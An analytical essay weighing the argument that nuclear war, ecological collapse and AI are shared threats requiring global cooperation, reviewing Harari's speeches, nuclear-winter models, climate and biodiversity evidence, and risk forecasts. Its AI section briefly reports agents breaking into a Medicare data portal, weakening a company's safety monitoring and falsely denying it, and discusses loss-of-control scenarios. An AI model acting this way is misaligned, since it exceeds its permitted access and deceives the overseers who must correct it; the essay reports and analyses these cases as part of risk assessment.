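# Runaway technology, ecological collapse and nuclear war as shared threats: the case for global cooperation

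## The argument and the terms it uses

According to the shared-threats argument for global cooperation, nuclear war, ecological collapse and powerful new technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI), endanger humanity as a whole, and states can avert these dangers only by acting together. Scientists, politicians and campaigners have made versions of this argument since 1945. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gave one of the most compact in a speech at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 23 January 2020. The Forum published the speech as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020).

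Harari named three "existential challenges": nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption. He assumed the first two were familiar and spent most of his twenty minutes on technology. He concluded that "no nation can prevent nuclear war or stop ecological collapse by itself", and that the same is true of regulating AI and bioengineering. Churm reports in *A.I. is as threatening as climate change and nuclear war* that he had told Euronews much the same in 2019. "Ecological collapse" covers at least two dangers, climate change and biodiversity loss, for which states have negotiated separate treaties.

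Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

1. Each of these dangers could ruin humanity.
2. Each arises from choices that are sensible singly and disastrous jointly.
3. No country can prevent any of them alone.
4. So global cooperation is needed.
5. Recognising the common danger gives states a reason to cooperate, and helps them do so.

Harari states premises 1 and 3 outright, but for premise 2 he offers only an example from technology. He says almost every country will claim that it does not want killer robots or genetically engineered babies, but must develop them first because it cannot trust its rivals. He does not show that nuclear war or ecological collapse comes about in the same way. The cooperation in premise 4 is limited to "a commitment to some global rules", without a world government or open borders. His model is the football World Cup, where France can play Croatia only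 because both accept the same rules. The comparison makes cooperation look easier than it would be, since both teams want to play and a referee enforces the rules. Harari concedes that agreeing on dangerous technologies will be much harder.

The speech presents premise 5 as an appeal to patriots, who must cooperate with foreigners to protect their compatriots, so "good nationalists must be also globalists". Someone could accept the other four premises and still reject this one, because a government may see a danger clearly and wait for others to deal with it. Harari draws hope from history: France and Germany no longer imagine going to war with each other, war kills fewer people than suicide, and most countries can keep defence spending to about two per cent of GDP. This record shows that states can restrain themselves, but not whether they did so largely from fear of a common catastrophe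 or because of trade, alliances or nuclear deterrence. Harari has also grown gloomier. In 2020 he compared the global order to a house that everybody inhabits and nobody repairs; by May 2026 he said that it was collapsing, in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein (Klein (2026), *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion*).

### Ruin, public goods and equilibrium

The word "existential" is used more strictly in academic writing than in most speeches. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk threatens very large worldwide harm from which humanity could recover, with the threshold often set at the death of a tenth of humanity. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild over two centuries would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. "Ruin"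 in premise 1 could mean either, and much disagreement about the argument comes from speakers who switch between the two meanings.

Premise 2 describes a collective action problem, a situation in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Climate change is the usual example. A stable climate is a global public good, meaning that nobody can exclude a country from it and one country's enjoyment does not reduce another's. Suppose that ten identical countries can each pay 1 to cut emissions, and that each cut yields benefits worth 3, shared equally among the ten. A country that pays gets back only 0.3 from its own cut, so paying leaves it 0.7 worse off whatever the others do. If all ten pay, each receives 3 and ends up 2 better off. But a country does best if the other nine pay and it does not, because it then receives 2.7 at no cost, which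 economists call free riding.

More generally, suppose each of N countries can make a cut that costs it c and produces a total benefit b, shared equally among them. The problem exists whenever b/N < c < b, because each cut then benefits the group overall but leaves the country making it worse off. Universal inaction is then an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. These payoffs make the situation a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Some other games have equilibria in which cooperation sustains itself.

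Nuclear deterrence is an equilibrium that people may welcome. Mutually assured destruction (MAD) means that each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Neither gains by attacking, so each refrains. The nuclear case fits premise 2 awkwardly. Emissions do their damage when every country acts in its own interest, whereas a war under MAD would more likely come from an accident, a misjudgement or a crisis that got out of control. The build-up of arsenals looks more like a collective action problem than the war itself does.

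### Three meanings of "runaway technology"

People use "runaway technology" to mean different things. One is a race that nobody can stop because every developer fears falling behind. Harari imagines governments in such a race, each building killer robots because the others might. In a *WIRED* interview excerpted in *Yuval Noah Harari on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also describes business and political leaders who admit that going slower would be wiser but say they cannot trust their competitors to slow down too. The idea also applies to nuclear weapons. In January 2026, when the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads was about to lapse, the physicist Daniel Holz warned of "a runaway nuclear arms race", according to the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026).

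Another meaning is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not choose and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. The last is social disruption, where machines may do exactly what their owners want and still damage work, politics and personal freedom.

The Davos speech was mostly about social disruption. Harari described a fifty-year-old truck driver who loses his job to a self-driving vehicle and must retrain repeatedly, and a "useless class" of people for whom the economy has no use. He foresaw "data colonies", countries that foreign powers control through information about their politicians, judges and journalists. His equation, B × C × D = AHH!, means that biological knowledge multiplied by computing power multiplied by data gives the ability to "hack" humans. He imagined a future North Korea where a biometric bracelet reveals who is angry during the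 leader's speech. He also feared that governments and armies would breed intelligence and discipline into people at the expense of compassion. He set aside a robot rebellion as science fiction, but said that "far more primitive AI" would be enough to upset the global balance.

On this meaning, the argument is weak from the start. A country that ends up supplying data to foreign firms has suffered a serious harm, but humanity survives and may undo it. Only the dictatorship scenario approaches an existential risk, and then only if such regimes covered the world and nobody could ever overthrow them. Premise 2 is also doubtful, because a ruler who fits every citizen with a bracelet has got what he wanted, so the result is not explained by a trap among equals. Harari tries to answer this problem by reminding his wealthy audience that Stalin's state watched the communist elite more closely than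 anyone else. That gives the elite a reason to worry, but the ruler has less reason to. The danger is also not common in the way premise 5 requires, because if AI enriches a few hubs and bankrupts other countries, as the speech predicts, the hubs have something to gain. A government can also do a fair amount alone, by retraining workers and protecting privacy at home, though it cannot stop a firm in San Francisco or Beijing from compiling files on its judges.

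A runaway race fits premises 2 and 3 much better, since each participant might prefer a general slowdown and none will slow down alone. But whether a race ends in ruin depends on what it produces. Harari told Davos that "it doesn't really matter who wins the arms race" because humanity will lose. That holds only if the winner suffers along with everyone else. The leaders in his *WIRED* interview believe instead that whoever first builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will dominate the world. Anyone who believes this has a reason to speed up.

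States have the strongest common interest in preventing escape from control, because a system that nobody can steer threatens its maker's country as well as the others. Such an escape could happen without rivalry, since a single developer with no competitors could make the same technical mistake. An agreement between states might provide more time and spread good precautions, but somebody would still have to discover how to keep such systems under control.

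Harari has moved towards this last concern since 2020. In September 2023, *Fortune* reported that he saw AI as an "alien species" that could trigger human extinction (Taylor, 2023). In 2025 he backed a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Back in Davos in January 2026, in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he called AI a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He likened leaders who want AI to fight their wars to the British king of legend who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries and lost the country to them. In October, in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that humans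 were still in control but could lose it very quickly through wrong decisions. He wanted the race to superintelligence stopped or paused, but not AI development as a whole.

Yet he still sees millions of AI boyfriends and girlfriends reshaping the minds of a generation as a greater danger than robots shooting people in the street, he told Klein. He most fears "collective dementia", according to Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*, in which AI systems take over finance, law and administration and make them so complicated that people understand them no better than cows understand the bond market. He returned to the theme with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), released on 18 November. According to the Romanian article *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI*, he contrasted the mental self-destruction that AI makes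 possible with the physical kind that nuclear weapons threaten. Similarly, in warfare, AI increasingly picks the targets while humans still pull the trigger, he told *The Economist*, in remarks carried by Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*.

He expressed an early version of this idea in the 2020 speech, where he guessed that at most one per cent of people understood the financial system and that within a couple of decades nobody would. He now describes an escape from control that happens through social disruption, without a rebellion. This brings his version closer to premise 1, because people who no longer understand the institutions that rule them may be unable to take power back.

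It also makes AI harder to group with nuclear war. In 2020 Harari presented the two as problems of the same kind. In 2026 he insists that AI is "not like the atom bomb", because a bomb cannot decide whom to hit. If he is right, arms control is a less helpful precedent than the speech implied, since it had to restrain only the governments that owned the weapons. His evidence for the new position is uneven. He told The Nerve's audience that no less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and that chickens do not control humans. This comparison leaves out that people design, train and test AI systems, which chickens never did with humans.

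One of Harari's remedies is a national ban on legal personhood for AI, so that no AI system could own a bank account or run a company. Any parliament could pass such a ban, but Harari acknowledges that a small, rich country such as Qatar might welcome millions of AI-run companies, which would then do business everywhere else. Premise 3 therefore applies even to this measure.

### How the dangers came together

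In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Harari remarked that humanity once had only nuclear war to destroy itself with and now has "an entire menu". Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, trace how these threats multiplied, starting with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Bronson headed the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which is part of that history, so the account is partly an insider's.

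In June 1945 a group of these scientists sent the US government the Franck Report, in which they predicted a dangerous and costly arms race and argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. They proposed demonstrating the bomb publicly in an uninhabited area instead, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Members of the group then founded the Bulletin to educate the public, and its first issue came out four months after the bombings.

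Ten years later the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists issued the Russell-Einstein Manifesto (1955), which warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". The signatories asked to be heard as human beings rather than as members of any nation, which was an early form of premise 5. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Beard and Bronson credit Pugwash with vital groundwork for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Governments also had their own reasons for agreeing to all three, and it is hard to establish how much the scientists contributed.

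Writers added the environment to the list of shared threats gradually. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), an attack on the careless use of pesticides, named chemical contamination, along with nuclear extinction, as the central problem of the age. In 1982 an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme published *Common Security*, which argued that neither side in the Cold War could make itself safe at the other's expense. A year later the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues physically linked the two dangers through the hypothesis of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. The commission on environment and development under Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Norwegian prime minister, applied Palme's reasoning to ecology in *Our Common Future* (1987) and counted nuclear war among the gravest threats to the environment.

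AI was most visibly grouped with nuclear war in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as Gizmodo noted, along with many researchers. The statement did not list climate change. It also did not explain how the dangers arise or who must cooperate, so it supports only premise 1 of the argument. The Elders, a group of former statesmen and other public figures, later joined the Future of Life Institute in a wider appeal for "long-view leadership" on existential threats, including climate change.

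### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known emblem of the grouping is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin has published since 1947. Midnight on the clock stands for catastrophe. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, the wife of a Manhattan Project physicist, drew it for a magazine cover and set the hands at seven minutes to midnight, partly because it "looked good". The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved them to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, and to two in 1953, after both the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded thermonuclear weapons. The hands were furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes. The Bulletin began to take climate change into account in 2007 and later added "disruptive technologies", which include AI and biotechnology.

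Rabinowitch decided the time himself until his death in 1973. The Science and Security Board, a group of 18 specialists chaired by Holz, now decides it. Its members meet twice a year and consult colleagues and a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. On 27 January 2026 they moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives the reasons. Three conflicts involving nuclear powers threatened to escalate during 2025: Russia's war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June. China was adding warheads, the United States was planning a missile shield with interceptors in space, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was days from expiry. Atmospheric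 carbon dioxide had reached 150 per cent of its preindustrial level. The board also cited "mirror life", synthetic cells whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, because such cells might evade the normal checks on growth. It described the rise of nationalistic autocracy as a "threat accelerant".

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) covers mainly misuse and over-reliance among the risks of AI. It lists disinformation, the design of new pathogens and the use of opaque systems to advise on nuclear decisions, and has little on AI that escapes control. Only one of the four remedies in the board's main statement is addressed to the international community as a whole, which the board asks to prevent the creation of mirror life and reduce the chance that AI helps to create biological threats. In another, the board asks the United States and Russia to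 resume talks on limiting their arsenals, and all nuclear-armed states to avoid destabilising missile defences and explosive tests. The board also wants the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, and the US Congress to support renewable energy.

Critics object that the Clock looks like a measuring instrument but doesn't measure anything. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), called it a political stunt and observed that it stood further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the far calmer 2007. Anders Sandberg, who studies existential risk, has complained that its "grab bag" of threats can induce paralysis. People at the Bulletin largely concede that the Clock is not a measurement. Bronson explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the board does not get the time by feeding data into computers.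 An interview in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* describes how the Bulletin asks its experts to set aside all nuance and say whether things are getting better or worse. Bronson has also admitted that it is hard even to say what midnight would be for climate change. The Bulletin's president, Alexandra Bell, calls the Clock a metaphor and a call to action.

Taken that way, a move of the hands is a useful sign that a group of well-informed people think the situation has worsened. It is weak evidence for the argument as a whole, though, because the board counts the breakdown of cooperation among its reasons for moving the hands and so assumes premise 4. Nor can anyone convert 85 seconds into a probability of catastrophe or a number of deaths.

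## How much harm each danger could do

Premise 1 is that each danger could ruin humanity, but some may cause only a global catastrophe and others an existential one. The type of evidence also varies between dangers. Physicists can calculate how smoke from a nuclear war would affect sunlight, and climate scientists can check their models against long temperature records, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI system escaping control.

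### Nuclear war

Blast, burns and radiation would kill people mainly in and around the countries under attack. Elsewhere the greatest danger is famine set off by fires. The heat from a nuclear explosion over a city can ignite materials kilometres away, and the shock wave starts more fires among the rubble. If there is enough to burn and the weather allows, these fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards.

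How long soot stays in the air depends largely on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes it within days or weeks. Above roughly 12 kilometres there is almost no rain and the air mixes slowly, so soot can stay for years. It also absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the soot higher. As the soot spreads around the world, the ground below becomes darker, colder and drier. Growing seasons shorten, harvests fail, and countries that normally export food keep it for themselves.

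In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues followed this chain with linked models of climate, crops and fisheries. The review *Extinction of the human species* sums up their results as more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. The team modelled several sizes of war:

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
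|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, largest | 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest nuclear war modelled, the world's main crops yield 7 per cent fewer calories over the first five years. In the largest, the loss reaches about 90 per cent by the third or fourth year. PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable* describes a separate crop model at Penn State that gives similar losses for maize, with 7 per cent after a regional war and 80 per cent after a global one.

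The famine figures also depend on what governments do. The modellers assumed that all international food trade stops, people eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock, and each country feeds as many of its people as it can while the rest starve. Under the most generous assumptions, in which households waste no food, people eat all the feed grain and the world shares food equally, there would be enough for everyone even after the largest India–Pakistan war, but not after a US–Russian war. Much of the death toll from the India–Pakistan war would therefore come from a failure to share food, as well as from the cold.

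Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, estimate on slightly different assumptions that famine after a US–Russian war would kill about 6 billion people. They think the models probably understate the harm because they leave out fallout, ruined transport, shortages of fertiliser and seed, and the breakdown of social order. Another omission, soot's damage to the ozone layer, matters less. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that it would cause at most 9,800 extra skin-cancer deaths in the first 10 to 15 years after a small regional war. Losses of fertiliser and pesticides, which *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* discusses, could do far more damage by cutting crop yields further.

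The main scientific dispute is about how much soot from a nuclear war would reach high altitude. Reisner and colleagues (2018) work at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, they simulated the fires from the smallest India–Pakistan war, whereas earlier studies had assumed an amount of soot at high altitude. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far from the usual 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres and soon washed out. The cooling was much weaker than in earlier studies, and none of the runs produced a nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot high up, they got roughly the same climate as the earlier studies, so the two sides largely agree about the effects of soot that does get there.

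Robock's group objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, had ended the simulation too early, and had left out the heat that rising smoke gains when clouds form. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the team answered the fuel objection with new runs and defended its wind speed and the length of its simulation, but accepted that cloud heating needed more research. The team also conceded that its simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities built mostly of concrete.

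Scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, then showed that the climate effect depends heavily on how much fuel burns. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) found no global effect if the fires burn 1 gram of material per square centimetre. At 16 grams, with a hundred simultaneous fires like past urban firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

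Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists' positions in this dispute tend to vary with their employer. University researchers generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which have an interest in a credible nuclear strike, generally doubt it. The Livermore result only partly fits that pattern, since it allows for both outcomes. Robock and his co-authors also have a political aim, as they present the treaty banning nuclear weapons as a way forward, but neither side's motives are evidence of how a modern city would burn.

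In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the whole chain without running its own models. It found that the uncertainty is greatest over the fires and over human behaviour afterwards, and that it grows with every step. The committee's largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number behind the figure of 5.3 billion. A climate simulation described in the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* also produces years of severe disruption after a small war. More simulations would not settle the argument, which is mostly about what happens before the soot reaches the stratosphere. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

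The usual threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, now roughly 820 million people. The largest scenario for a US–Russian war has 360 million direct deaths, so the war would cross that threshold only through famine, disease or social breakdown. With severe cooling, the death toll would be several times the threshold. Extinction looks less likely, because even in the worst modelled case Australia still grows enough wheat to feed its people and New Zealand suffers less than most countries. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), was inclined to think that even a typical nuclear winter would not be an existential catastrophe, because survivors in those two countries might keep their technology and institutions. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, objects that much of that technology depends on global supply chains.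 This is a good reason to doubt a quick recovery, but a weaker reason to expect extinction.

### Climate change

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C since preindustrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Current policies would lead to 2.8°C by 2100, with further warming afterwards, according to the latest United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projections, reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Warming would be 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges. The outlook worsened mainly because the United States left the Paris Agreement and researchers revised past emissions upwards.

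These are central estimates, and the climate could respond more strongly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely cause between 2 and 5°C of warming, and probably between 2.5 and 4°C. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, puts the chance of 4.5°C or more from a doubling at 18 per cent. That looks high compared with the IPCC's ranges, but even a 5 per cent chance would matter a good deal for a danger this large.

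Tipping elements are parts of the climate system that keep changing by themselves once warming passes a threshold. Kemp reports that six of the 16 that scientists have assessed are highly likely to tip between 1.5 and 2°C of warming, including tropical coral reefs and the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. In an essay for the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024*, the Earth scientist Johan Rockström estimates that losing those two ice sheets would commit later generations to 10 metres of sea-level rise, but would not bring an abrupt collapse. At about 3°C, he writes, more than 2 billion people would live in places hotter than those where human societies have mostly developed.

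None of this is an estimate of deaths. For 3°C of warming to kill a tenth of humanity, it would have to be accompanied by something like simultaneous harvest failures, mass migration or war. Researchers have studied such chains of events much less than they have studied temperature. Kemp cites a survey in which over 60 per cent of IPCC authors expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, yet fewer than a tenth of the temperatures mentioned in the IPCC's reports are that high.

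Some scholars expect milder harm. The economist William Nordhaus concluded in 2012 that climate change was perhaps not catastrophic for the globe, and David Frame and Myles Allen had earlier called it "tough, but endurable". The philosopher William MacAskill finds it hard to see how even extreme warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. These scholars can point out that warming is slow enough for people to adapt and that cheap renewable energy has made the highest emissions scenarios less likely.

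Kemp replies that Ord and MacAskill each substitute an easier question. Ord asks whether heat would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill asks whether it would end large-scale farming, but people could die out even if neither happened. Kemp also objects to defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's "longterm potential". Ord wants humanity to work out what its potential is only after it has made itself safe, so until then nobody can say exactly what it must protect.

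Kemp's deeper objection is that "is climate change existential?" is a bad question, because no hazard does its damage alone. The Maya city of Caracol came through one drought with little sign of breakdown. A similar drought later coincided with a lasting crisis, after war and inequality had weakened the city. Kemp also imagines a future in which governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A nuclear war stops the spraying, the suppressed warming returns within decades, and the survivors then face an engineered disease. If everyone died, it would make little sense to name just one of these as the cause. Kemp says nobody knows whether climate change could lead to human extinction.

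This is persuasive about extinction, but some questions about a single danger are still useful. Governments, for example, need to know at least roughly how much worse humanity's chances would be with 3°C of warming than with 2°C, other things being equal.

Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, treats the narrower question of global catastrophe as answerable. He calls an event a global catastrophic risk if there is any chance that its severity exceeds a threshold. The risk is more than trivial if that probability reaches some minimum worth acting on. Uncertainty about how bad an event will be usually raises the probability. For example, if severity follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2 on some scale, and catastrophe begins at 10, a standard deviation of 2 gives a chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 30,000. Doubling the standard deviation to 4, with the same mean, raises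 the chance to about 1 in 44.

Uncertainty about climate damage is a reason for concern, and Baum concludes that climate change should count as a global catastrophic risk until research rules it out. SJ Beard and colleagues argued in 2021 that nuclear winter has a clear mechanism for causing catastrophe and climate change does not. Baum answers that both have one in extreme cases, nuclear winter through cold and climate change through heat that the human body cannot bear. Moderate cases of both, he says, depend on complicated chains of famine, disease and conflict.

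Baum's argument shows that the risk exists more convincingly than it shows how large the risk is. Almost any poorly understood event has some chance of passing the threshold for catastrophe, and people can choose how high that chance must be to count. Baum accepts this, noting that climate change and nuclear winter may be equally good examples of catastrophic risks and still differ greatly in size. He also suggests that it may be more useful to think of climate change as a factor in other catastrophes than as a catastrophe by itself, a view close to Kemp's.

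On present projections, warming will most likely harm very many people severely and cause losses, such as reefs and ice sheets, that nobody can reverse on a human timescale. A global catastrophe is possible, particularly if warming is high and governments respond badly. Human extinction from warming alone seems very unlikely.

### Biodiversity loss

The best-known measure of wider ecological damage is the planetary boundaries framework, which sets limits for nine processes that keep the Earth system stable, including climate, fresh water, land use and the integrity of the living world. Rockström writes that humanity had crossed six of the nine limits by 2023. In September 2025 the *Planetary Health Check* from his institute in Potsdam added ocean acidification as the seventh limit crossed.

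Scientists place planetary boundaries cautiously, at the edge of what they consider safe. Crossing one means that the risk is rising, but a boundary is not a tipping point, so the seven crossings do not mean that collapse has begun or that seven catastrophes are under way.

IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, does roughly for nature what the IPCC does for climate. Its 2019 global assessment found that around a million species face extinction, many within decades. Its 2024 *Nexus Assessment* reported that every biodiversity indicator it examined had fallen by 2 to 6 per cent a decade over the previous 30 to 50 years. Neither figure can be converted into an estimate of human deaths. Kemp notes that IPBES, like the IPCC, does not directly address the possibility of global catastrophe.

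Individual ecosystems have thresholds. A coral reef can turn quickly into a bed of algae, and heat and deforestation could turn much of the Amazon rainforest into savannah, which would affect rainfall across South America and the global carbon cycle. It is much less clear whether the living world as a whole has a threshold. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues argued in 2012 that it might be approaching one. Barry Brook and colleagues answered the following year, in *Does the Terrestrial Biosphere Have Planetary Tipping Points?*, that forests and grasslands on different continents are only weakly connected and respond to pressure in different ways. If so, many local collapses would add up to a fairly smooth global decline.

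Kemp cites early findings that one collapse can trigger another, and that larger ecosystems may collapse faster than smaller ones once they start. The climate and the oceans connect distant places, so a cascade is conceivable. But there is no agreed number of species, or area of habitat, whose loss would tip the whole biosphere into collapse. The Earth Commission, a group of scientists who set limits for a stable and just planet, recommends keeping at least 50 to 60 per cent of natural ecosystem area intact, as a safety target rather than a measured tipping point.

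Biodiversity loss is the hardest of the dangers to fit under premise 1, because there is little evidence that it could ruin humanity by itself. Extinction is permanent, however, and losing pollinators, fisheries and fertile soil could ruin whole regions. Biodiversity loss could also make a famine or a pandemic worse.

### Artificial intelligence

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) groups the ways AI could lead to disaster by cause. In misuse, someone uses AI to do harm. One person might design a pathogen that would once have needed a team of specialists, or attack the computers that run a power grid. The paper classes loss of control as misalignment, and the gradual loss of human influence that Harari fears as systemic risk, which can arise even if no AI system behaves badly.

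The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, and the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population. An engineered disease might kill more than either. But to cause extinction, it would also have to reach isolated populations and leave too few survivors to rebuild.

Loss of control is more plausible as an extinction risk, because a capable system with hostile goals could anticipate resistance and look for survivors, which soot and heat cannot do. Baum accordingly treats runaway AI as an exception to his rule that people might adapt to even very severe catastrophes. But the system would need both goals that conflict with human survival and the means to act on them, and people would have to fail to notice or stop it in time. Sceptics can doubt any of these conditions.

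A gradual loss of human influence might kill nobody. Like the dictatorships Harari described, it would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of humanity, so mass unemployment can qualify. This makes their catastrophes hard to compare with the famine estimates above, which count deaths.

The direct evidence concerns much smaller events. Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, such as car crashes and biased hiring. Cases of misbehaving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, are more relevant to loss of control. OpenAI had published 19 such cases by mid-October 2026, according to *Fortune*. One agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. In two cases that OpenAI described later that month, agents treated routine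 instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The conditions favored the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

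The incidents are evidence that agents sometimes work around their overseers outside the laboratory, and the tests are evidence that agents can attack well-protected computers. Both are steps in the loss-of-control scenario, and critics could dismiss them as speculation a few years ago. Neither the incidents nor the tests show that a system seeks power for its own sake, could survive a determined effort to shut it down, or could kill everyone if it controlled computers. The number of published incidents also doesn't show how common they are, because it depends on how many tasks agents perform and how much companies choose to disclose. The lack of disasters so far is weak comfort, because the systems that worry people most do not exist yet.

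AI researchers are divided on the danger. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control AI, the median rose to 10 per cent. A specific event cannot be more likely than the general one that includes it, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the answer. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but it doesn't reliably establish how likely the danger is.

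### Comparing the probabilities

Two sets of estimates cover several dangers at once. Ord gives his own judgements in *The Precipice*. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts spent several months of 2022 making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. The table gives the group medians.

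| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Specialists in the danger: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| All causes, including others | about 17% | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

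Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree on nuclear war, and the specialists are more worried than either. Ord's figure for AI is about 26 times the superforecasters'. Individual estimates for AI vary much more, from below 0.01 per cent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to above 99 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy, who writes on AI safety.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. Ord's existential catastrophes also include futures in which billions of people survive under permanent tyranny or civilisation collapses and never recovers. The broader definition makes a large difference for AI, because many of the feared outcomes leave people alive. Ord's estimates also cover a period about 20 years longer.

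The choice of participants also affects the estimates. People who think AI could end the world are more likely to study the question, so specialists may start out worried, but outsiders may know too little about the technology. Months of debate barely brought the two groups closer. The superforecasters don't have a clear advantage here, since they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two. Their median guess for when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. It happened in 2025, which suggests that both groups underestimated the pace of AI but doesn't show which is right about extinction.

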